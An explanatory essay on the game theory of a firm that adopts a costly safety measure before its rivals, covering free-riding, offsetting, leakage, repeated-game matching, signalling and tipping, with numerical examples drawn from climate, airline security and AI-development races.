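# Cooperation and exploitation when firms adopt costly safety measures before rivals

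## What a firm risks when it adopts a costly safety measure first

When a firm pays for a safety measure before its competitors do, its risk depends on how they respond. The firm bears the cost at once, while companies that have paid nothing get part of the benefit. Those companies may copy the measure, or they may use the firm's slower pace to win its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits David Hume with stating the general problem explicitly around 1740: two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies and argued that competition could push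 each of them to spend less on safety than all of them would prefer.

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, sell software for running power grids. If either firm's product fails badly, customers will distrust both firms and governments will restrict both. Firm A decides to test its next version for six extra months. The tests make a disaster less likely, which benefits B as well as A, because A cannot make the industry safer for itself alone.

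Economists call such a benefit a collective good, or public good. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined it as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once one member has it. Most safety measures only partly fit this definition. Six months of testing may also give A a more reliable product to sell than B has, and A has reason to care what B does only if the extra sales don't cover the full cost of the testing. Askell and colleagues list the losses that sales may never make up: money spent on testing and research, limits on the product itself (such as a self-driving car that must go slower), revenue from systems the firm refuses to build, and time, which matters most where the first company to reach a market keeps the customers.

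Here, the first mover is the firm that adopts a costly safety measure before its rivals have done so or promised to. Business writers use the term for the company that reaches a market first, but a first mover in the sense used here may well reach it last. A follower is a rival that chooses after seeing what the first mover did, whether or not it adopts the measure.

### Four replies open to the rival

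After A adopts a costly safety measure, B may match it by adopting a comparable one in response. It may free-ride, carrying on as before while benefiting from the safer industry A paid for. It may offset, cutting its own testing because A's tests have already lowered the danger. Or it may exploit A's restraint by releasing early and signing up the customers who did not want to wait.

Free-riding and exploitation often go together, but they hurt A differently. A rival that only free-rides causes A no loss beyond what A has already spent, while one that exploits A leaves it weaker than before. Olson saw why this is a problem in markets in particular. A lobbying group member who prospers may pay a larger share of the group's costs next time, but a competitor who prospers becomes a stronger competitor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of two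 AI firms choosing how fast to develop, in which each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with the other's.

Offsetting can occur only when firms choose how much safety to buy, so it does not appear in examples where they can only adopt or refuse. It arises because, as Olson noted, whatever a member of a group receives free from the others reduces its incentive to buy more at its own expense.

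Theories of free-riding usually assume that one member's contribution won't lead others to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions under which the free-rider problem arises: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing costs a member more than that member gains from it, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. The last condition is plausible for a taxpayer or a voter, but it is in dispute for one of three or four large companies that watch one another closely. Olson treated group size as decisive here, because in a very large group nobody notices whether one member has contributed, so nobody has a reason to react, while in a small group they may.

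### Two payoff tables

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes a story about two invented AI firms, each deciding whether to delay a release to finish its safety work. For the narrator, an executive at one of the firms, the best outcome is to rush while the other firm delays, because the firm that rushes takes nearly all the business. It is acceptable if both firms delay, worse if both rush, and worst if the narrator's firm delays alone.

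Game theorists call a situation with this ranking a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are arbitrary except for their ranking.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not adopt** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 5 by holding out. If B holds out, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by holding out. A therefore does better by holding out whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both hold out and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by adopting. Letting A go first does not help. If B sees A adopt, B still holds out to get 5 instead of 3, and A gets 0 instead of 1.

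A small change in the numbers produces a different game.

| Assurance game | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A does not adopt** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A firm that holds out while the other adopts now gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by adopting too, perhaps because customers have started to ask which supplier skipped the tests. Each firm wants to adopt if the other will, and to hold out if the other won't. Sen (1967) named this the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Philosophers also call it the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Skyrms (2001) retells in *The Stag Hunt*. In the story, hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps to his post, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare.

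How sure of B must A be? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B adopts. Adopting brings A 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4*p*. Holding out brings 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which comes to 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Adopting is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

Adopting and waiting have equal expected value when the chance that B adopts is exactly 2/3, and adopting is better when the chance is higher. So A can want the measure, believe that B probably wants it too, put the chance that B adopts at 60 percent, and still do best by waiting.

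The threshold depends on the payoffs. Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), more to gain from joint adoption, less to lose from adopting alone, less to gain from holding out against an adopter, and a worse result if nobody adopts. In this table, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aversion to being the "sucker" whose contributions others free-ride on, apart from the money lost. If that aversion leads A's managers to rate lone adoption at −1, they need to be 75 percent sure that B will adopt. Having more rivals also makes adoption harder to justify. In Sen's game, as Hammond (2008) restates it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, adopting is best only if all the others adopt. With the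 same payoffs and three rivals who decide independently, A would need to think each of them about 87 percent likely to adopt.

The analysis so far assumes that neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own. If B can see what A has done, Askell and colleagues point out, the relevant probabilities are the chance that B adopts given that A has adopted, and the chance that B holds out given that A has held out. In the assurance game, B does better by adopting once A has (4 against 3), so A should go first if it is confident that B's payoffs are those in the table. If A is unsure of B's payoffs but knows that B will never adopt unprompted, A's expected payoff from adopting is 4 times the chance that B follows, while holding out gives it a certain 2. Adopting is then better for A only if that chance exceeds 1/2.

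The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives an even lower figure, 1/3. Although this seems encouraging, B has no reason to match in a single round, because it gets 5 by holding out. It would need a reason from outside that round, such as the prospect of meeting A again.

Which game an industry is in therefore matters a good deal, but people often assume the answer. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor complained that scholars widely treat the provision of public goods as a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether the preferences fit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, brings less than its advocates expect and makes the opponent more likely to race.

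Some situations fit neither table. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players earned 2 points per round when both played unsafe and only 1 when both played safe, so within a single round they had no common interest in safety to betray. The accumulating risk of losing everything made the game a dilemma. Over a whole race, a player could expect 59 points if both always played safe, and 68 points multiplied by the chance of surviving if neither ever did. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected score only when the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent. Two firms that disagree about the size of a danger may also disagree about whether they would both gain from joint safety.

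### When one firm will pay alone

Both tables treat the firms as equals. Olson showed that inequality can be enough to get a collective good paid for, without any matching. Suppose a measure costs 30 and is worth 100 to an industry of four firms. The largest firm gets 40 of that benefit and the other three get 20 each. The largest firm gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost, so it will pay even when it knows nobody will help. Each smaller firm would lose 10 by paying alone, but gets its 20 without paying if the largest firm adopts the measure. Olson's general condition is that an actor will pay alone if its share of the group's total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total (here, 0.4 against 0.3).

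Olson called the result a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries carry disproportionate shares of the burden in NATO and the United Nations. He used the word for any disproportion between benefits and sacrifices, and disclaimed any moral conclusion. This is milder than exploitation in the sense of the four replies. The small firms in the example rely on the large one but don't take its customers.

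The large firm will find it hard to bargain with the small firms to contribute more. It can only threaten to do less itself, and Olson observed that carrying out this threat would hurt the large firm more than the small ones, so they need not believe it. The large firm will also buy too little safety for the industry as a whole, because it stops when the next unit costs more than its own share of the benefit.

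Olson mainly had groups outside the market in mind, and competition can reverse the result. If paying alone also loses the large firm 15 worth of business to the smaller firms, its gain of 10 becomes a loss of 5, so it does not pay. When several firms each have a large enough stake to pay alone, each may wait for another to do so. Olson acknowledged this in a footnote but doubted that they would all keep making this mistake for ever.

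### When a later move counts as a match

A firm with a large stake may thus adopt a measure without expecting anyone to follow, and a rival may later adopt the same measure for reasons unrelated to the firm. Companies in one industry face the same accidents, customers and legislators, so they often make similar moves at about the same time. Such moves do not always mean that rivals followed the first firm's example. A rival's move counts as a match only if it came afterwards, was costly, and would not have happened anyway.

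B's decision to adopt a testing programme has to come after A's, and the dates of their announcements may not show whether it did. If B announces its programme a week after A, B had probably been preparing it for months.

A firm gives up almost nothing by issuing a statement of principles that doesn't change its release dates, budgets or products. If it answers a rival's six-month delay with only such a statement, it is free-riding, even if the statement sounds cooperative.

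The hardest thing to establish is that B would not have adopted the measure without A's example. A grid failure at a third company may have alarmed both firms, a law already scheduled to take effect may oblige B to run the same tests next year, or B's own product may have failed in a trial, giving it reason to act regardless of A. Nobody can observe what B would have done without A's example, so the evidence is always indirect. For example, B may have rejected the measure shortly before, or similar firms that faced the same shock and the same law but did not compete with A may not have adopted it. B's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, because a company may prefer to present a borrowed measure as its own idea. A's adoption may also persuade legislators that the measure is practicable, and they may then require it of everyone. A's example mattered in that case, but B's adoption should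 not count as a match because the law required it.

People disagree about how rivals will respond to a firm that adopts a costly safety measure first. Some expect rivals to exploit the firm, benefiting from the protection it pays for and using its restraint to take its business. Others expect rivals to follow, because seeing the firm take a costly step gives them a reason to do the same. A more cautious view is that a firm should move only when its rivals are bound to move too, either by law or by promises that each firm keeps only as long as the others do.

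## The case that rivals take advantage of the first mover

A rival can undo part of a first mover's work without intending any harm, because the first mover's effort reduces what the rival can gain from its own. Hoel (1991) modelled this in *Global environmental problems* for countries that emit the same pollutant. Each country pays for its own abatement (the amount by which it cuts emissions), but every country benefits from the total, and each further tonne abated is worth less than the one before. When one country abates more than its own interest requires, another tonne becomes less valuable to the others, so they abate less and offset part of the extra effort.

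### How much of the extra effort survives

Suppose now that A and B each choose an amount of safety effort, *q*₁ and *q*₂, which add up to *Q*. Each firm gains 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 from the total and pays *q*² for its own part. An extra unit of effort is then worth 12 − *Q* to each firm, whoever supplies it. That is 12 when nobody has done anything, and 6 once the firms have supplied six units between them. B's next unit costs it 2*q*₂, which rises with the amount B already does. B stops where cost and value meet:

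12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ = 2*q*₂, which gives *q*₂ = (12 − *q*₁)/3.

This is B's best reply, the choice that serves B best given what A does, and A's best reply has the same form. The only outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its amount is 3 units each. If they decided together, they would count each unit's value to both firms, set 2(12 − *Q*) equal to 2*q*, and choose 4 units each.

Suppose A moves to 4 alone, perhaps hoping that B will do the same. B's best reply drops to 8/3, or about 2.67.

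| | A's effort | B's effort | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself | 3 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| The firms decide together | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 48 |
| A moves to 4 alone | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 41.8 | 50.7 |

A loses 3.2 and B gains 5.7. A would have lost 1.5 even if B had stayed at 3, because A's fourth unit costs more than it is worth to A. B's cutback takes away the other 1.7. B ends up better off than under full cooperation, while doing less work than before.

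A's move still raises total effort by two thirds of a unit and the firms' combined payoff from 90 to 92.4. Hoel likewise found that when one country does more, total abatement rises, though by less than that country's own increase. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, restate his condition for the countries' combined welfare to rise too: the leading country must value a further tonne of abatement no more than the others do. The complaint in this simple case is that B gains more than the whole increase in the combined payoff, which leaves A worse off.

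The more rivals A has, the more of its extra effort they undo. Two firms like B would undo half of whatever A adds, and four would undo two thirds. The share also depends on how steeply costs rise. In the five-country version of Sturm and Weimann's model, where costs rise more steeply than here, the other four countries undo 40 percent.

Hoel did not derive A's first move from self-interest but assumed that the leading country gets an additional benefit from every tonne abated anywhere, which might stand for its citizens' wish for a cleaner world. In the example, A would have to value each unit of total effort at 2.67 more than before for 4 units to be its best choice. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, points out that a country that counted only its ordinary costs and benefits would never make the first move.

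### Acting before a negotiation

Hoel found that a country that cuts its emissions before negotiating weakens its bargaining position, and that total emissions after the talks can be higher than if it had waited.

In the example, B can take advantage of A's early move by refusing a deal it would otherwise have signed. Suppose the two are about to discuss a standard of 4 units each. If neither has moved, B gets 45 without a deal and 48 with one, so it signs. If A has already gone to 4 and cannot go back, B gets 50.7 without a deal and would lose 2.7 by signing, so it refuses. Total effort then stays at 6.67 instead of reaching 8. A more flexible deal than an equal split might still persuade B, but equal splits are common. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, observe that environmental treaties often call for the same proportional cut from everyone. They cite the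 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate as an example, with roughly similar percentages for industrial countries.

A could still secure the deal by paying B to sign. If the firms share the gain from agreement equally, total effort goes back up to 8, and A finishes with about 43.6 and B with 52.4. The public gets its safety, but A loses through both its effort and the bargain, and ends up worse off than if it had stayed at 3 and never negotiated.

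All of this depends on A being unable to reverse its early move. If B believes that A will return to 3 units after failed talks, B's alternative to a deal is worth 45 again, and moving early has not weakened A's bargaining position. A measure that A can cancel is therefore less risky to adopt before a negotiation than one that A has already built into its plants and equipment.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes how countries bargain over emission limits after some of them have invested in renewable energy. Those countries can meet a low limit cheaply, so they end up with a smaller allowance, while countries that invested little get better terms by pointing to their high costs. Countries that foresee this invest less before the talks. If the investments matter enough, the prospect of a treaty can leave everyone worse off than having no treaty.

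### A first mover that looks after itself

In the last two examples, A was generous. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, considered a selfish first mover and found that total contributions tend to be smaller than when everyone chooses at the same time.

Suppose A can fix its effort before B chooses and knows B's best reply. Total effort will be *q*₁ + (12 − *q*₁)/3, or 4 + 2*q*₁/3. Each unit that A adds raises the total by only two thirds of a unit, so A gains only two thirds of 12 − *Q* from it. A sets this equal to the cost of its next unit:

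(2/3)(8 − 2*q*₁/3) = 2*q*₁, which gives *q*₁ = 24/11, or about 2.18.

B raises its effort to 3.27, which makes up part of the shortfall, but total effort still falls from 6 to about 5.45. A's payoff rises slightly to 45.8, while B's falls to 39.9.

Here the first mover takes advantage of its rival, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. In both cases, the cause is that each firm does less when it knows the other will do more. This case is worse for total effort than the one where the first mover is generous, because the total ends up lower than if nobody had gone first. Sturm and Weimann's five-country calculation gives a similar result. When the leader can commit first, its abatement drops from 30 units to about 18, the others barely respond, and the total falls from 218 to 211.

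In the case Varian treats most fully, each unit contributed to the shared good costs the same, however much a party has already contributed. The follower tops up the first mover's contribution to the level it would have chosen alone, so it contributes one unit less for every unit the first mover supplies, until it contributes nothing. Only one of the two ends up contributing. If the party that values the good less moves first, it contributes nothing, and the other provides as much as it would have anyway. If the party that values the good more moves first, it may also contribute nothing and leave the job to a rival that wants less done. With Varian's illustrative utility function, it does so unless the rival's valuation is below about 37 percent of its own. Varian also let the two bid for the right to move first, and the party that valued the good less always bid more.

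Brandt found a related incentive when countries do not know one another's costs. If B thinks that safety is expensive for A, B expects A to do little and does more itself. In the example, if B believed that A's effort cost twice what it really does, B would supply about 3.4 units instead of 3. A therefore has a reason to claim that its costs are high, and a conspicuous safety effort would reveal that they are lower than it claims.

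The selfish first move works only if A cannot add to its effort later. Once B has settled on 3.27, A's best reply is 2.91, above the 2.18 it committed to. If B expects A to increase its effort, B has no reason to do the extra work. A firm can bind itself to a small effort by fixing a year's safety budget in advance, but hardly by announcing a short test that it could extend at any time. Followers may also resent a small first contribution. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) confirmed the lower total in the laboratory, but late contributors sometimes punished early ones who had given little.

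### Activity moves to the laggard

So far B has responded only to the value of safety, but markets give it another reason to do less. When a careful country produces less of something harmful, buyers turn to suppliers elsewhere, who then produce more of it. Economists call the part of the reduction that is offset this way leakage. Copeland and Taylor quote the economist Scott Barrett's warning that polluting industries will move to countries outside a climate agreement and raise emissions there. They also mention a common estimate that leakage would cancel a quarter of the industrial countries' cuts.

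Copeland and Taylor split an outside country's response into three effects. One, the free-riding effect, occurs even if prices stay the same. When other countries cut pollution, the outsider gets a cleaner environment without doing anything, and its government gives up part of that improvement in exchange for more goods by allowing more pollution.

The substitution effect comes from prices. Cuts elsewhere raise the world price of polluting goods, so the outsider's producers want to make more of them, which causes leakage. The higher price also leads its consumers to favor a cleaner environment over those goods, but this response is smaller than the producers' as long as the country produces any polluting goods.

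The income effect depends on whether the country exports or imports polluting goods. When the price of these goods rises, an exporter grows richer. Richer citizens want a cleaner environment, so a government that acts for them tightens its limits. An importer grows poorer, and its government loosens them.

Without trade, only the free-riding effect exists, and an outsider always emits more when others emit less. With trade, the income effect can lead the outsider to emit less instead. Copeland and Taylor show that if the poor South exports polluting goods and its citizens' demand for a clean environment grows fast enough with income, cuts by the rich North will lead the South to cut too, out of self-interest and without any treaty. Under the same conditions, if the South cut first, the North would become poorer and emit more.

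In the simplest case, the country makes only polluting goods, and an extra tonne of pollution does the same harm however much is already in the air. To rise fast enough in this case, the amount its citizens would pay to avoid that tonne must grow more than in proportion to their income. Copeland and Taylor grant that the strength of such policy responses is unclear, but they fairly point out that free-riding is also a policy response, and one that economists had been willing to assume.

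Their reply is serious when applied to countries, but I doubt it extends to firms without further argument. Citizens who grow richer want cleaner air for its own sake. If B grows richer by taking A's customers, it can afford more testing, but its owners will want that testing only if it is profitable.

Leakage may also distort what the first mover does at home. Hoel (2001) found that when countries trade but don't cooperate, each has an incentive to choose a policy that leaves it worse off than it could be with emissions in every country unchanged.

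### Losing the share that made its care matter

A firm's caution protects only the people who use its products. Suppose A and B each supply software to fifty power grids. In a typical year, 2 percent of A's grids and 3 percent of B's suffer a serious failure, an average of 2.5 failures across the industry. A adopts new tests that halve its own rate, which lowers the expected total to 2. But the tests also delay A's next version, and some customers switch to B rather than wait. Each switch raises that customer's risk from 1 percent to 3 percent. Once twenty-five have switched, the expected total is back to 2.5. If more follow, the industry is more dangerous than it was before A adopted the tests, although neither firm's product has become worse.

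This calculation assumes that B was less careful than A from the start. If B's rate had also been 2 percent, A would have to lose all fifty customers before the benefit vanished. The assumption that B was less careful is worse for A but more likely, because the firm that adopts a safety measure first will often be the one that was already more careful.

A can lose influence to B as well as customers. A large supplier helps to write technical standards, regulators ask its engineers what is feasible, and its revenue pays for safety research that other firms can use. If A shrinks, B takes over these roles. A also has less money for its next round of tests, while B has more for its next product, so a small loss can grow. The argument is strongest where speed decides who leads, as in many models of AI development.

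Taken to its limit, though, this reasoning would rule out every costly measure. If A must keep its share to have influence, and any use of that influence reduces its share, then A can never use it. A firm that never intended to pay for safety could make the same argument. To show that it is not just making an excuse, A must name what it is saving its position for, such as a standard that regulators will settle next year, and explain why the influence it would lose over that outcome matters more than the measure's benefits now.

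### What has to be true for rivals to react this way

The offsetting result depends on extra effort adding less benefit as total effort grows. For some dangers, it adds more. If a disease can enter a country through any port, strict quarantine at one port achieves little while another stays open, and its value rises when the other port tightens its rules. Each port's best response to more effort by the other is then to increase its own, as in the assurance game.

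The argument also assumes that both firms know what safety costs and what it is worth. Brandt drops this assumption in a second model, where costs are similar across countries and one country has privately learned that they are low. When that country cuts its emissions, the others learn that abatement is cheap and abate more. But Brandt also finds that the country that moves first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it has probably overestimated that response, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the value of the prize.

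In Hoel's model, as in the numerical example, everyone chooses once. If the firms meet repeatedly, B has to consider how A will respond next year if B does not cooperate this year. But Harstad shows that free-riding can also get worse over time, because a country that invests little today can expect to emit more tomorrow, which pushes the others to emit less and invest more. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, looked for conditions under which two countries would pollute less by acting separately than by negotiating. When one country is indifferent to the environment and both follow simple rules, he found that this happens only if the other cares a great deal about future generations and has little bargaining power.

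Finally, nobody in the example punishes a laggard. After A has gone to 4, B gains only about 0.17 by cutting back from 3 to 2.67, so a very small penalty, such as one lost contract or an awkward question from an insurer, would stop it. Getting B to match A would take far more. B would lose 2.67 by going to 4, so it will do so only if customers, regulators or A itself can impose a larger loss than that for doing less. Hoel left out such pressure and said explicitly that he had not considered whether one country's action might lead others to behave similarly.

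## The case that rivals follow the first mover

A rival (B) can follow a first mover (A) without any goodwill. B may adopt A's measure because it expects that A will otherwise drop it, because B is now convinced by A's spending that the danger is real, or because A's adoption has made the measure more useful or cheaper for B too. B may also have to adopt the measure under a law that A helped to pass.

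### Meeting again next year

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, B has no reason to match A. But if the firms face the same choice every year, each can follow a trigger strategy, adopting the safety measures as long as the other does and stopping for good the first time the other does not.

Let *T* be what a firm gets by holding out against an adopter (5), *R* what it gets when both adopt (3), and *P* what it gets when neither does (1). Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Matching for ever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Holding out brings *T* once and *P* in every later year. Matching is at least as good when

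*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*), that is, when *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2.

The weight *δ* reflects both B's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If B discounts next year's profits by 10 percent, its *δ* is 0.9 when the rivalry is sure to continue. If there is an even chance that the rivalry will be over by then, *δ* drops to 0.45 and B does better by holding out. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both firms know which year will be the last. Nobody can punish a firm for holding out in that year, so both will hold out. Since they will do so whatever happened the year before, neither has a reason to cooperate in that earlier year, and the same reasoning applies to every year back to the first.

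B must also expect A to notice a lapse. If A detects one only with probability *q*, the threshold for *δ* with these payoffs rises to 1/(1 + *q*), which is 2/3 when A has an even chance of detection and 0.8 when it has a one in four chance. If A would punish a lapse for only one year, B gains 2 now and loses 2 a year later, so it lapses unless it cares about next year as much as this one. Two years of punishment are enough if *δ* is at least 0.62. Harstad finds the same pattern in climate treaties, where poor monitoring or short punishments may force countries to settle for smaller emissions cuts.

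However, parties that cannot sustain full cooperation can sometimes sustain a smaller amount. In Harstad's simplest example, countries need a *δ* of 1/2 to sustain the cuts that would be best for the group, but a *δ* of 1/4 is enough for cuts half as large. Two firms that could not hold each other to a six-month delay might hold each other to a three-month one.

The threat to stop must also be believable. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains little by burning more fossil fuel, so its neighbours may doubt that it would do so to punish them. Harstad shows that the best treaty may therefore limit green investment. Under other conditions, the treaty should increase investment, because a country with renewable energy is also less tempted to cheat. Similarly, a safety measure that A cannot cancel makes A more reliable but leaves it with nothing to withdraw if B lapses.

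The argument so far covers only whether cooperation lasts once both firms play this way. It is just as stable for both firms to hold out, because if B will never adopt the measures regardless of what A does, A can do no better than hold out too. A's first move starts cooperation only if B already has a conditional policy, such as copying what A did the year before.

A can test for such a policy by adopting the measure for two years and giving up if B has not adopted it by the second. If B does not copy, A gets 0 instead of 1 in each of those years. If B does, A gets 0 in the first year and 3 in every year after that. The trial is worth making if the chance that B copies is above about 10 percent when *δ* is 0.9, or about 32 percent when *δ* is 0.7. A trial that will probably fail can therefore still be worthwhile for a patient firm, particularly if the firm would lose little by it. This is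 part of the reasoning behind the psychologist Charles Osgood's Cold War proposal to begin with small steps. But the trial only reveals B's policy, and if B has decided never to follow, A's example gives it no reason to reconsider.

### A costly act as evidence

B may also hold out because it does not know how much a measure is worth. A can tell B, but A benefits when B does more, so B has reason to discount what A says. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get others to follow voluntarily when she has an incentive to mislead them. One answer, which he called leading by example, is that she puts in the effort first herself.

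Zhou (2012), in *Essays on Microeconomics*, analyzes a version in which three workers share their output equally. Suppose each unit of effort produces 6, of which every worker receives 2, and *x* units of effort cost a worker *x*²/2. If all three know these figures, each supplies 2 units, because a third would cost the worker more than the 2 they would receive from it.

Now suppose that only one of the three workers knows how productive effort is, and that she moves first. The other two infer it from her effort, and in equilibrium each supplies half as much as she does. An extra unit from her therefore draws half a unit from each of them and brings her 4 instead of 2, so she supplies 4 units and they supply 2 each. The combined payoff rises from 30 to 36, though it would be 54 if all three did what was best for the group.

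The others can trust her example because faking it would leave her worse off. If a unit of effort really produced only 3, she could fool them by supplying 4 units, but her payoff would be 0, compared with 2 if she supplied the 2 units that fit the truth.

The leader's followers do no more than they would have done if they had known the facts all along. Komai (2007) points out in *Leading the Ignorant* that the whole gain in Hermalin's model comes from the leader working harder. Her extra work leaves her with 8 and each follower with 14, whereas she and each follower would have had 10 if everyone had known the value of effort from the start. If A can prove a danger by letting B check its test results, A loses less by doing that than by persuading B with an unusually long delay.

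An example can sometimes lead B to do more than the facts would. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) describes such a case. Each of two players has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and a contribution pays each player an amount that is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5. When the amount is 0.75, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma: contributing costs a player 1 and brings back only 0.75, but if both contribute, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 1. Players who know the amount contribute only when it is 1.5.

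If only the leader knows the return and she goes first, she contributes when it is 0.75 as well as when it is 1.5. The follower sees her contribute but cannot tell which of the two returns applies. The average is 1.125, more than the 1 he gives up, so he copies her. He would refuse if he knew the return was 0.75. In a laboratory test, a leader's example raised contributions only when she knew something the follower did not, although the experiment in *Leadership in Teams* provided more support for reciprocity as the explanation.

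In both models, one person's effort does not make another's less valuable, so the offsetting that Hoel and Varian described does not occur. Potters and colleagues acknowledge that if effort did have this effect, contributing in sequence would often lower total contributions, even when the leader had private information.

The follower's ignorance can also work against him. Komai's leader is an average member of the group and shares its interests. A leader with different interests may draw the others into something that benefits only her, and Komai suggests American public support for the war in Iraq as a possible example. Firms seldom have the same interests as their rivals. If A has fallen behind, it would like B to slow down so that A can catch up, whether or not there is any danger.

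B therefore has to ask whether a firm with nothing to report would have accepted the same cost. Suppose each month of delay costs a firm 2 if it has found no flaw in its product, but only 1 if it has found a serious one, because delaying also reduces its risk of selling something faulty. Either firm would gain 6 if B were convinced and delayed too. A firm that had found nothing would then be willing to delay for up to three months to fool B, so a two-month delay wouldn't show that a firm had found a flaw. A firm that has found one must delay slightly longer than three months to convince B. If delay cost both kinds of firm the same, B couldn't tell them apart by how long they delayed.

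Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, apply this reasoning to countries about to negotiate an environmental treaty. Each country knows privately whether pollution harms it a lot or a little. A badly harmed country cuts its emissions before the talks, by just enough that a less harmed country would not gain by imitating it. The others conclude that the problem is more serious than they thought and accept stricter limits, so total emissions fall.

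Hoel found the opposite, because in his model other countries learn nothing about the problem from an early cut. In the first of Brandt's earlier models, they learn only that cutting is cheap for the first country to cut, so they leave more of the cutting to it.

Brandt and Nannerup's result depends heavily on the later treaty, which must set stricter limits for everyone when one member turns out to suffer more from pollution. If every country had to make the same fixed cut whatever its circumstances, no country would have a reason to signal how badly it is harmed. The badly harmed country must also gain more from the others' cuts than it loses through its own tighter limit. Otherwise it would rather pollute more and appear unharmed.

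These conditions are harder to meet among firms. B has little reason to care how much a failure would hurt A, unless the two are negotiating an industry standard that takes A's losses into account. B should respond far more strongly to evidence that its own products share the flaw.

### When each adopter makes the next more willing

B may know everything about a measure and still wait, because the measure does little for B when other firms haven't adopted it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem for airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening catches a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from another carrier. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in another paper called *Interdependent Security*, write that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta. The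 bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that the airport of origin had.

In the earlier paper's example with two airlines, a bombing costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 95. An airline that does not screen has a 10 percent chance of checking in a bomb, and a partner that does not screen adds a 20 percent risk. If the partner screens, an airline's own screening saves it an expected 100. If the partner does not, screening saves only 80, because a fifth of the time the partner's bag would have caused the loss anyway. Each airline therefore wants to screen only if the other does, as in the assurance game.

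With ten airlines and the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives these values:

| Other airlines already screening | Value of screening to one more airline | Covers the cost of 95? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7 | No |
| 5 | 91.4 | No |
| 6 | 93.5 | No |
| 7 | 95.6 | Yes |
| 8 | 97.8 | Yes |
| 9 | 100 | Yes |

A lone first mover loses 13.3 and raises the value of screening for each of the others by less than 2. Even if six firms move first, the other four stay out, and the six would rather withdraw because each pays 95 for protection worth 91.4. If a seventh joins, the last three follow one after another out of self-interest, and every firm ends up with protection worth 100.

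Kunreuther and Heal credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea of tipping, in which once enough members of a group take a step, all the others want to take it too. Heal and Kunreuther call a set of members whose adoption can bring this about a critical coalition. They show that getting the smallest such coalition to adopt is the cheapest way to move from no adoption to universal adoption.

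One firm can be enough to get all its rivals to follow if their costs differ. Suppose A screens for reasons of its own, and the other nine airlines have costs of 83, 85, 87 and so on up to 99. Once A has moved, screening is worth 83.5 to each of the others, so the airline with a cost of 83 joins. That raises the value to 85.4, which brings in the next airline, and so on until all ten are screening.

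If the fifth airline's cost is 90 instead of 89, the chain stops at four airlines, because screening is worth only 89.4 to the fifth. Paying that airline the missing 0.6 would lead it to adopt screening, and the remaining five would follow. But to an outsider, this industry looks much like one in which the six holdouts would need far larger incentives. A cannot tell which kind of industry it is in unless it knows its rivals' costs, which they may have reason to overstate.

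Heal and Kunreuther find that tipping also requires a measure that leaves its adopter partly exposed to others' lapses. When a measure protects its adopter completely, each new adopter reduces the others' incentive to adopt it. A perfect vaccine, for example, is worth less to a person when everyone else has had it. Similarly, an airline such as El Al, which inspected transferred bags as well as its own, gained less from doing so as other airlines improved their security.

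### The first mover pays for the learning

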